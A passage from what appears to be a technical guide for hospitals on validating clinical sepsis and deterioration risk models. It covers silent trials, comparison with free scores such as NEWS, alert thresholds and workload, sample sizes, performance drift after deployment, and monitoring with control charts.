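The order that analysts use as the cutoff strongly affects whether they can detect leakage. In the Boston trial, discarding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not reduce the AUROC under Sepsis-3, but this test could hardly have found leakage. The team had already set the onset of sepsis at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had never counted most of the discarded scores.

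The lactate test was more informative because it was not part of that definition. Counting only the scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could occur if the patients left in the comparison were sicker, since sepsis is more common and harder to pick out among sicker patients. Dutta and colleagues write that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly under any definition, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.14. Still, 0.75 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the scores carried some information that the doctors had not yet acted on.

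Analysts can also mistakenly make the model look worse than it is by cutting off septic patients' scores early but keeping other patients' scores for the whole stay, which gives the other patients more time to reach a high score. Analysts should apply the same cutoff rule to everyone.

Researchers usually report the median warning time only among patients the model flagged before they deteriorated, which leaves out those it missed. Edelson and colleagues instead counted a missed patient as having zero hours of warning. Their median describes all the patients who deteriorated, so flagging only the easy cases can't improve it.

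### Usual care and free scores

Nurses and doctors already look for sepsis, so the hospital has to estimate how much the model would add. From the silent trial, it can count the septic patients the model flagged before anyone ordered a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and measure how long those patients then waited for one of those orders. Among septic patients the model caught at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the model's median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. If nurses already use a screening checklist, the analysts should evaluate it on the same patients.

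The hospital should also compare the model with a free score, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). NEWS gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness, and a nurse can add them up without a computer. According to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, NHS England requires the revised version, NEWS2, in its ambulance services and acute hospitals.

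The best comparison of vendors' scores with free ones is about clinical deterioration rather than sepsis. Edelson and colleagues tested six scores at seven Yale New Haven hospital campuses between 2019 and 2023. They defined deterioration as death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. To compare the scores fairly, they set each one's moderate threshold to match the sensitivity of a National Early Warning Score (NEWS) of 5, and its high threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7.

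| Score | Availability | AUROC | PPV, moderate threshold | Deteriorating patients caught, high threshold | Median warning in hours, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Vendor | 0.90 | 17% | 76% | 11 |
| NEWS | Free | 0.83 | 10% | 67% | 8 |
| NEWS2 | Free | 0.83 | 9% | 65% | 6 |
| Rothman Index | Vendor | 0.83 | 7% | 47% | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Vendor | 0.81 | 6% | 54% | 1 |
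| Modified Early Warning Score | Free | 0.76 | 8% | 65% | 5 |

Two of the three vendor scores performed no better than scores a nurse can calculate by hand. A hospital that compared the Epic index only with the Modified Early Warning Score, and only by AUROC, would have concluded that the Epic index was better. The threshold of 65 that Stanford used for the Epic index would have detected only 30% of the deterioration events at Yale.

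There are reasons to be cautious about these results. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind the winning eCARTv5. The researchers calculated eCARTv5 and the free scores from past records, while the Epic and Rothman scores came from live systems, which may have put those two at a disadvantage. In two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. But eCARTv5 kept its lead when its developers counted every observation in another large dataset. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports AUROCs of 0.83 for eCARTv5 and 0.77 for NEWS.

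AI models seem to have a clearer advantage in predicting sepsis in emergency departments. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* pooled 98 of them and found an average AUROC of 0.87, against 0.66 to 0.74 for older rule-based scores. Nearly all the variation among the AI results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. A hospital can calculate NEWS from the vital signs it already records, so comparing a vendor's model with that score takes little extra work.

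### Subgroups

Hospitals need to measure sensitivity and false alarms for each group of patients, as well as AUROC, because the same alert threshold applies to everyone. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for all ages. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, slightly above the overall figure, but the alert caught only 35% of those with sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% but also flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Sensitivity varied less by race, from 57% to 63%.

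Small groups make such figures uncertain. Only 54 of the patients under 34 had sepsis, so the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be from 22% to 48%. The hospital should report the number of cases beside each result and should not assume the model is safe for a small group just because the test found no significant difference. If a gap is large but the group is too small to show whether it is real, the hospital can extend the trial or have nurses keep screening those patients by hand.

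### The alert threshold

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 stays a month, 4% of them with sepsis, and sets the threshold so that the model catches 60% of the septic patients. The number of false alerts then depends on the specificity. At that sensitivity, Wong and colleagues found a specificity of 83% at Michigan and 94% at Emory.

| Per month | 83% specificity | 94% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 48 | 48 |
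| Septic patients missed | 32 | 32 |
| False alerts | 326 | 115 |
| PPV | 13% | 29% |

The columns differ in how well the model separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients, which the hospital cannot change. It can change only the score threshold, and it has to find its own because the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

Software often suggests the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. This rule treats a percentage point of each as equally valuable, which is rarely sensible for an uncommon event. In the Boston data, one point of sensitivity is 58 septic encounters and one point of specificity is 1,927 encounters without sepsis, so using this rule means accepting 33 more false alarms to catch one more case. The rule led to a threshold of 9, which flagged 82% of the septic patients but also 21% of all encounters.

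A better approach is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each true case, or how many patients staff can examine, and set the threshold accordingly. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only when clinicians would accept many false alarms per case, and PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold. Whatever method the hospital uses, it should choose the threshold on one part of the data and report the accuracy on another, because a threshold will look slightly more accurate than it is on the patients used to choose it.

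### Alerts per nurse per shift

At 83% specificity, the example hospital would flag 374 patients a month. That is about six per 12-hour shift, or one for every ten of the 60 nurses on duty. This average is based on one alert per stay and an even spread of alerts across the hospital, so it may understate the workload for some nurses.

If each flagged patient sets off four alerts on average, nurses receive about 25 alerts per shift. Alerts cluster soon after arrival. Tuttle and colleagues found that 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% later. If 70% of the alerts occur in the emergency department, where ten of the nurses work, each of them gets nearly two per shift, while the other 50 nurses share seven or eight. If each check takes ten minutes, nurses across the hospital spend a total of about four hours per shift on alerts. At 94% specificity,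 the number of alerts and the time spent checking them would fall by more than half.

The figure of four alerts per patient is an assumption, but a hospital can count the actual number during a silent trial. It should apply the same rules for repeating and silencing alerts that it plans to use after go-live, and show the count to the nurses who will receive the alerts.

### How many cases are enough

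In one month, the example hospital sees 80 septic patients. If the model flags 48 of them, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but chance alone could move that figure considerably. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error, where *s* is the sensitivity and *n* the number of septic patients, is:

margin = 1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*]

With 80 cases, about one month's worth at this hospital, the margin of error is 11 percentage points either way, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 400 cases, the margin is about 5 points, so the hospital needs about five months of data.

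The estimate of specificity settles much faster because 1,920 patients a month do not have sepsis. After one month, its margin of error is under 2 percentage points. The hospital will therefore know early how many false alarms to expect, but a committee that stops the trial then because "the numbers look stable" won't know how many septic patients the model misses.

A small hospital with 200 stays a month and the same sepsis rate would need more than four years to collect 400 cases. It can instead run the model on several years of past records, or pool its results with those of similar hospitals, provided they all use the same label and method. A short silent trial is still worthwhile to check the data connection and the number of alerts.

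### The decision to go live

There is no agreed pass mark. Edelson and colleagues cite a proposal that a deterioration score should reach 50% sensitivity at its moderate threshold and 10% PPV at its high one. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might balance alert fatigue against better decisions, but the Boston model could not reach that at any threshold. Edelson and colleagues prefer to match each score with NEWS and compare the PPVs. This comparison is more useful than a fixed number because it shows the hospital whether the product performs better than a score it could use for free.

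The hospital can switch the model on everywhere, limit it to certain units, ask the vendor to retrain it, or reject it. The Boston results would support starting in the emergency department, where the model ranked patients best, and leaving out intensive care. The written decision should give the model version, the threshold, the outcome label, the dates of the test, the results for each unit and subgroup, and the names of those who approved it. It should also state what the hospital expected before the test, so that nobody can lower the standard afterward. The hospital should keep the same record if it rejects the model, because a later committee may otherwise buy the product without knowing that it failed.

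Even a good result shows only that the model could help. Fosset and colleagues distinguish measuring a model's performance from showing that using it improves patients' outcomes, which takes a trial or another design that can isolate the effect of its use. A silent trial can't show that effect because nobody acts on the scores. A hospital could introduce the alert on some wards before others and compare the results, but few hospitals would have enough deaths from sepsis to detect a modest effect.

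### Recurring local validation

Some researchers want local tests to replace external validation, in which developers or others test a model at a few hospitals and treat a good result as evidence that it works in general. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *All models are local* (2023) that every hospital should test a model before switching it on and regularly afterward. They borrow the idea from software companies, which routinely monitor and update the models they run.

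They mainly argue that many clinical models use "operational inputs", meaning data about how a hospital delivers care, such as which tests doctors order and when. These differ between hospitals even when the patients are alike. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. They also note that researchers tend to choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will buy the model. The shorter version in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that only a local test can account for how a hospital's staff respond to the output.

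When a hospital lacks the data to test a model, Youssef and colleagues recommend a silent pilot rather than relying on good results from a similar hospital. They argue that nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two hospitals are, and that two with similar patients may still have very different workflows and equipment. A silent pilot is a good solution for common events, but a small hospital could run one for a year and still not know the model's sensitivity for rare events.

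Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, accept the case for repeated local tests but keep external validation as the first step. They would require a model to pass a test on at least one outside group of patients before regulators certify it and any hospital tries it. Several of them work for x-cardiac, a Berlin company, so they see the problem partly from the manufacturer's side, but they are right to put external validation first. Without it, every hospital would have to find out on its own that a model was bad. The 2021 Michigan study was useful to other hospitals because it was external to Epic.

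Hellmeier and colleagues also identify practical limits. Repeated testing is feasible only if the hospital can obtain the true outcomes with reasonable effort, ideally automatically, because each test requires establishing again who had the disease. If the outcome is rare, there may be too few cases for both retraining and testing. If the test shows that accuracy has fallen, a hospital can stop using the model but generally cannot retrain it alone, because only the manufacturer has the necessary access and the regulatory responsibility for the change.

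External validation can rule out a poor model before hundreds of hospitals spend months on it, so Youssef and colleagues go too far when they suggest it may not be necessary. But version 1 of Epic's model performed so differently across health systems that no hospital could have predicted its own results from a study done elsewhere.

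## Why risk scores get worse after they go live

A vendor's risk score normally keeps the same formula until someone updates it. If its accuracy changes in the meantime, the cause is a change in the patients, how often the predicted event occurs, the data that reach the model, how doctors treat people, or the response to the alerts. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model therefore has an expiration date, usually an implicit one.

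These causes of drift don't all affect the same performance measure, so a hospital that tracks only AUROC can miss a decline that another measure would show.

| Cause | Example | What is likely to move first |
|---|---|---|
| New patient mix | The hospital cancels elective surgery, so its remaining patients are sicker | Number of alerts |
| Rarer event | Fewer patients need hospital care | PPV and calibration |
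| New codes, tests or record systems | The laboratory reports a result under a new code | Share of inputs that are missing, late or unusual |
| Change in care | Doctors take fewer blood cultures | Rate and timing of recorded cases |
| The model's own effect | Staff respond to an alert and prevent the event | PPV and calibration, from the first day of alerts |

Risk scores often get worse for several reasons at once. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new coding standard can change both a model's inputs and the definition of its outcome.

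### Sicker patients, more alerts

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals' patient mix within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 9% or 10% of inpatients each day. Three weeks after that case, it flagged 21%.

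Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of inpatients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. Wong, Cao and colleagues attribute the higher percentage of patients who triggered alerts to the cancellation of elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. But cancellations alone could not have raised the total number of alerts, so the additional ones must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition had worsened.

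The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the surge does not prove that the model had become less accurate. More than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and many of the alerts may have been for people in danger. However, most hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, which made even a correct alert less useful. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many.

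A count of alerts can reveal such a change within days, whereas a reliable estimate of sensitivity may take months of cases. The count is less informative when the patient mix changes slowly. Version 1 of Epic's model ranked patients less well at hospitals with more cancer patients. If a hospital opens a cancer unit, the model's ranking may get worse in the same way while the number of alerts rises only a little.

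### A rarer event

The largest study of drift is *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). It examines the Care Assessment Needs score, which the Veterans Health Administration uses to rank more than five million primary care patients by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The study analyzed 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. It took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020, calculated with the original weights, and checked outcomes the following March. It counted the top 10% of scores as flagged.

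PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate (the share of patients without the event whom the model flags) rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. The researchers estimate that this rise added 18,288 false positives, a modest increase over the about 456,000 veterans the score wrongly flagged in the first year. Sensitivity stayed near 48% and AUROC was stable, but calibration was poor in the groups with the highest predicted risk.

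PPV probably fell mostly because the outcome became rarer. The share of veterans who were hospitalized or died dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the score still flagged 10% of them because it is a percentile. If sensitivity had stayed the same, this drop alone would have lowered PPV to about 14.4%, close to the figure that Kolla and colleagues observed.

This would also explain why removing inputs didn't help. The researchers identified 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted, including office visits, hospital admissions and albumin tests. They retrained the model without them, but its performance declined just as much. A hospital that finds a shifted input therefore can't assume it has found the cause of the decline.

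The pandemic, which Kolla and colleagues associate with the drift, was probably not its only cause. About 2.7 of the four percentage points were lost between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and the 90-day follow-up for the later group was nearly over when American hospitals began canceling care in mid-March 2020. The study lists better data and new diagnostic criteria among the things that can change how often an outcome appears in the records.

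The decline also made one of the agency's quality measures less reliable. Several of its offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion who survived 90 days without being hospitalized rose from 61% to 69%.

An outcome can also become rarer over many years. In a British example from *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a cardiovascular risk model increasingly overestimated risk as the disease became less common in primary care, though the error was not large.

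### New codes and new tests

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by the health news outlet STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which the AUROC of one sepsis model fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. No hospital had ever used the model. The researchers could not obtain the commercial models sold by Epic and Dascena, so they built imitations from the inputs those vendors were known to use.

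The researchers used public records from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained each model on patients treated in 2008–2010 to predict the onset of sepsis six hours ahead from 24 hours of data, then tested it on later patients without retraining. They built each imitation as both a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements hour by hour.

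| Imitation model, AUROC | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
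| Dascena inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer version of the international system of diagnosis codes. The models' training data contained only the old codes, so the models could no longer identify diabetes or heart failure in new patients. When the researchers left the codes out, the neural network's AUROC in the final period was 0.671 instead of 0.525.

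The famous loss of 0.20 is a poor guide to Epic's first model, which was a logistic regression. The logistic imitation lost 0.08, and leaving out the diagnosis codes made almost no difference to its decline. Yang and colleagues call the coding switch a major cause of degradation, but their results support that only for the neural network. They also acknowledge that a hospital could have retrained its model. Still, the experiment shows how badly a complex model can fail when a hospital changes its codes and nobody adapts the model. The Dascena imitations, which used only age and vital signs, declined less.

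A change in one laboratory test usually matters less. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, uses to predict hospitalization from 48 inputs. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood, and by mid-2023 its monitoring system had detected a change in the results. Eighteen months after the switch, the change would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. The effect would have been greater if the model had relied more on that enzyme.

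Staff can also change an input by filling in a form more carefully. *From prediction to practice* tested an administrative rather than clinical model, which predicts which patients will miss a scan. Its most informative input was the recorded reason for the appointment. Staff entered "None Given" for about 13% to 15% of appointments in 2015–2019, but that share later fell to 5% or 6%. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 in validation to 0.61 in a 13-month silent test, which the researchers attribute partly to shifts like this one.

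### Changes in care

Medical practice also changed in the Boston records. Between the first and last periods, the number of blood cultures fell by 16%, swabs by 57%, and screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, by 86%. Over the same years, the average onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours into the intensive care stay.

Under Sepsis-3, the recorded onset of sepsis depends partly on when doctors take samples, and they were taking fewer in the first ten hours, so a later recorded onset did not necessarily mean that patients had become septic later. A later recorded onset can make a model's warnings appear to come earlier, and sepsis can appear rarer when doctors order fewer cultures. A hospital that compares this year's accuracy with last year's therefore needs to check whether its doctors still order the tests that the outcome label depends on.

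Doctors' habits can affect a model's inputs too. The University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland uses a model called BEACON to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. *A global log for medical AI* reports that its scores depended on the age of the latest lactate result. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to associate the lack of a recent test with lower risk, because doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient.

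If a hospital using the model cut back on routine lactate tests, its risk scores would probably fall even though its patients were just as ill. Sensitivity would then fall too, and there might be fewer alerts, which staff could easily mistake for an improvement. The model's developers had anticipated this problem, but an earlier test found only a minor effect because it excluded times when measurements were missing.

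### When the alert prevents the event

An alert that works can make the model look worse, because every event that staff prevent turns a correct warning into an apparent false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure, which doctors may prevent with fluids and hydrocortisone.

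Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score flags 100 patients and that 30 of them would develop low blood pressure without an alert. Another 20 cases occur among patients the score does not flag. PPV is 30% and sensitivity is 60% (30 of 50). Once the alerts are live, staff prevent 12 of the 30 cases:

| | Before alerts | After alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the event | 30 | 18 |
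| Flagged patients without the event | 70 | 82 |
| Unflagged patients with the event | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 30% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 47% |

Both measures have fallen, even though the formula is the same and 12 patients are better off. The measures fall further when staff can prevent more harm. At Stanford, the alert was associated with about ten percentage points fewer escalations of care among patients at the threshold. An audit that counted escalations would have classed many of the alerts that helped prevent one as false alarms.

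Recalibrating the model on the new data, the obvious repair, can then harm patients. The predicted risk for these patients falls from about 30% to 18%. If the alert threshold is 20%, they no longer trigger an alert, so they are treated later and the cases that earlier treatment had prevented occur again. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals" and finds that methods for avoiding it need more research.

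A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they do not get it and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a survival rate of zero. It looks accurate by the usual measures, although some of those patients might have lived with ECMO.

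A sepsis alert can look correct because it prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which some definitions of sepsis use as criteria. Alerts may also change the model's inputs. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate test in the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in the four hours after comparison times, though doctors may have ordered some of the post-alarm tests because they had noticed the same deterioration themselves.

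Results from a silent trial don't include these effects because nobody saw the scores. If PPV drops as soon as the alerts go live, the staff's response to them is a plausible cause. If it drops two years later with no change in how staff respond, drift is more likely.

### Four deployed systems

Kopanitsa measured four working systems over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed their formulas or thresholds. He reported AUROC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks vary as much as they should. A slope below 1 means the model's high predictions tend to be too high and its low ones too low.

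| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before launch | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 30-day risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

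For the deterioration and sepsis systems, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the change in AUROC was still within the margin of error. The scan-based system fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 and its slope could still plausibly have been 1.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* also found, in a simulation, that calibration was worse without updates. The average calibration error was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none.

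Kopanitsa also looked for early warnings in each system's input data. Calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing or late, and these gaps and delays appeared before calibration declined or at the same time. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nursing documentation. Changes in patients' demographics were almost unassociated with calibration. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, whereas the sepsis outcomes in this study took 3 to 14 days to arrive and the outpatient diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks.

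The study has serious limits. All four systems belonged to one organization, and they are anonymous, so no hospital can check whether its own product is among them. Kopanitsa excluded systems that had been retrained or given new thresholds, so the results describe models that nobody maintained. He did not adjust for the effect of alerts on outcomes, and that effect may account for some of the lost calibration. Missing inputs were associated with lower accuracy, but this does not prove that restoring the data would restore the accuracy.

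### How soon to expect a decline

The evidence that risk scores get worse after they go live is mixed. Xiong and colleagues write that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years of deployment. But Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift on any measure between the veterans' scores from 2016 and 2018, in a population large enough to reveal small changes, and the Boston imitations lost almost nothing in their first three years.

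Dutta and colleagues also detected no drift during their silent trial of nearly six months at Mass General Brigham, but they tracked only weekly AUROC and precision-recall figures, not calibration.

If nothing major changes, a hospital can reasonably hope that a sound model will rank patients about as well after two years as at the start. It should also prepare for a loss of 0.02 to 0.07 in AUROC over that time, the range across Kopanitsa's four systems. Calibration may worsen within six months, which matters most if staff read the score as a percentage or if the threshold corresponds to a particular risk.

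Models can fail suddenly at any age when the hospital or its patients change. A new code or test can change the inputs overnight, and a new patient mix can double the share of patients flagged within three weeks. Hospitals usually know in advance when they will replace a laboratory kit, upgrade the record system, open a ward or adopt a new sepsis protocol, though few could have predicted the pandemic. Checking the model soon after each of these planned changes is likely to catch problems that an annual review would miss for months.

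## Monitoring a live model and setting alarm limits

A hospital that tests a model only after planned changes will miss unannounced ones. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists and other experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. One had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. Another said their medical center did no monitoring about five years earlier but had since settled on checking each model once a year.

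A year is too long to wait between checks of a sepsis alert, but a hospital can't measure accuracy every day because outcomes arrive late and one day's cases are too few. A workable plan combines frequent checks of the model's data and alerts with less frequent measurements of its accuracy.

The times in the table are for a hypothetical hospital whose sepsis model flags 400 patients a month, of whom 80 have sepsis (a PPV of 20%). The model flags 60% of septic patients, so the hospital has about 133 septic patients a month.

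| Measure | What it can catch | What it misses | Time to a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Broken data feeds, new laboratory codes, slower charting | Values that arrive on time but are wrong | Hours to a day |
| Distribution of scores | A new patient mix, changed inputs | Errors that leave the overall spread unchanged | A day to a week |
| Number of alerts | Surges, or a model that has stopped flagging patients | The wrong patients flagged at the usual rate | A day or two for a doubling |
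| Model version | Unannounced updates | Changes outside the model | Immediate |
| Clinicians' responses | Alerts that staff ignore | Whether the ignored alerts were right | A week to a month |
| PPV | More false alarms | Septic patients the model did not flag | One to four months |
| Sensitivity | More missed patients | More false alarms | About three months |
| Observed against expected events | Predicted risks that are too high or too low | Poor ranking | About three months |
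| Results by subgroup | A failure in one group that the average hides | Changes in very small groups | Three months to several years |

### Signals that need no outcome

Each time the model produces a score, the hospital's software can record which inputs were missing and how old the others were. Analysts should chart both measures separately for each input. If a model uses 40 inputs and the feed for lactate results fails, the overall share of missing inputs rises by only 2.5 percentage points, but the share of lactate results missing jumps to 100%. Kopanitsa found that a gap like this can be an early sign of failing calibration. A result can also arrive on time but be wrong, so the hospital should also chart the average values of the most influential inputs.

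The distribution of scores can shift even when every input is present. Analysts often summarize the shift with the population stability index. They divide the scores into bands and compare each band's share of patients with its share in a baseline period:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives 0.25 as an example of an alarm limit for the population stability index. That limit can be much too loose. When the pandemic began, the share of inpatients whom Epic's first sepsis model flagged each day rose from about 10% to 21%. The index for that change is only about 0.1 if patients are divided into two bands, flagged and unflagged. Finer bands would give a higher figure, but a count of alerts is easier to interpret.

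The hypothetical hospital has about 13 alerts a day. That number can easily vary by four in either direction by chance, so an upper limit of 24 would rarely give a false alarm. If the number of alerts doubled, the count would usually cross the limit within two days. A 20% rise would take about a month to stand out, which is why *MLHOps* (2023), a review of running machine learning in health care, recommends using several time windows, such as a week and a month. The hospital should also compare Mondays with other Mondays, because workload varies over the week.

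A drop in alerts deserves the same attention as a surge. If the model starts flagging 200 patients a month instead of 400 and PPV stays at 20%, it catches 40 septic patients instead of 80, but the PPV chart shows no change.

An alarm from these signals warrants investigation but does not prove that accuracy has fallen. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a blood culture prediction tool over 3,035 emergency visits. The share of patients admitted to the hospital fell below its normal range, but the tool's monthly AUROC and its Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome) stayed within their limits.

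### What staff do with the alerts

Software can usually record whether a clinician accepted or dismissed an alert. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes two extremes. At two Duke hospitals, a system based on the National Early Warning Score sent 175,357 alerts, including more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the system had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. At the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis model called COMPOSER sent 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and staff usually accepted them. The hospital death rate among septic patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after launch, although a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the model caused the drop.

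A high override rate can mean that the alerts are wrong, that they come too late, or that nobody has time to respond, so it is a poor test of accuracy. In the two systems for which Kopanitsa had override or acknowledgment data, these rates had no clear association with loss of calibration.

Accepting an alert takes one click, so the hospital should also measure how soon someone examined the patient and what they ordered. Amusa and colleagues report that Duke's case managers could arrange extra help for only about a quarter of the discharges that Epic's readmission model flagged, a problem that a more accurate score would not have solved.

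### A control chart for PPV

A control chart plots a measure over time and marks the limits of its normal range. Hospitals have long used these charts in quality assurance, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains how to adapt them to clinical models. The aim is to distinguish chance variation from changes that need an explanation, quickly and with few false alarms.

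For the hypothetical hospital, the standard error of the monthly PPV is:

√[PPV × (1 − PPV) / number of alerts] = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

In a normal month, the measured PPV will usually be between 16% and 24%. If the true PPV falls to 15%, the monthly results will vary around 15%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Each month's result then has a 29% chance of being below an alarm limit of 14% and a 71% chance of being below a limit of 16%. The average number of months until the first alarm is 1 divided by the chance for the chosen limit.

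| Lower limit | False alarms, if PPV is still 20% | Average time to detect a fall to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (three standard errors below baseline) | 0.1% of months, or one in about 60 years | 3.5 months |
| 16% (two standard errors below baseline) | 2% of months, or one in nearly four years | 1.4 months |

For a sepsis alert, 16% is the better limit. It leads to one needless inquiry every few years, but the hospital finds the problem two months sooner. At a PPV of 15%, staff respond to 20 more false alarms every month than before.

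A large hospital can't use such a tight limit for every model, though. With 30 models and five charts for each, it would get three or four false alarms a month, and the monitoring staff would soon ignore them. It could keep the 2% limit for the few models that affect urgent care and use the looser one elsewhere.

These calculations assume that alerts are independent, so the chart should count one alert per stay. They also assume that the hospital knows its baseline. The PPV from the silent trial may be too high a baseline, because staff were not yet preventing events. Early live results are more comparable, but they may already include some deterioration. Across Kopanitsa's four systems, the calibration slope was on average 0.08 lower in the first three months of use than at validation. The hospital should therefore use the early live months as the chart's baseline and separately explain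 any gap between those months and the silent trial.

PPV covers only the patients the model flagged, so the hospital also needs to measure sensitivity. Three months of data include about 400 septic patients, which gives sensitivity a margin of error of about 5 points. Those cases are also enough to detect a gap of about 10% between observed and expected events. A group that makes up a tenth of septic patients has only 40 cases in that time, so the margin of error for its sensitivity is 15 points. Results for such a group are more useful when calculated over a year.

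AUROC should not be the main alarm, though it can stay in the quarterly report. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a heart failure readmission model whose AUROC met the accepted standard even though most of its high-risk flags were wrong.

### A hospital with 40 alerts a month

With a tenth as many alerts, or 40 a month, the standard error of the monthly PPV grows to 6.3 percentage points. A limit three standard errors below 20% would be 1%, so the chart would sound an alarm only if every alert that month was false. If PPV fell to 15%, the hospital would wait about 55 years on average for an alarm.

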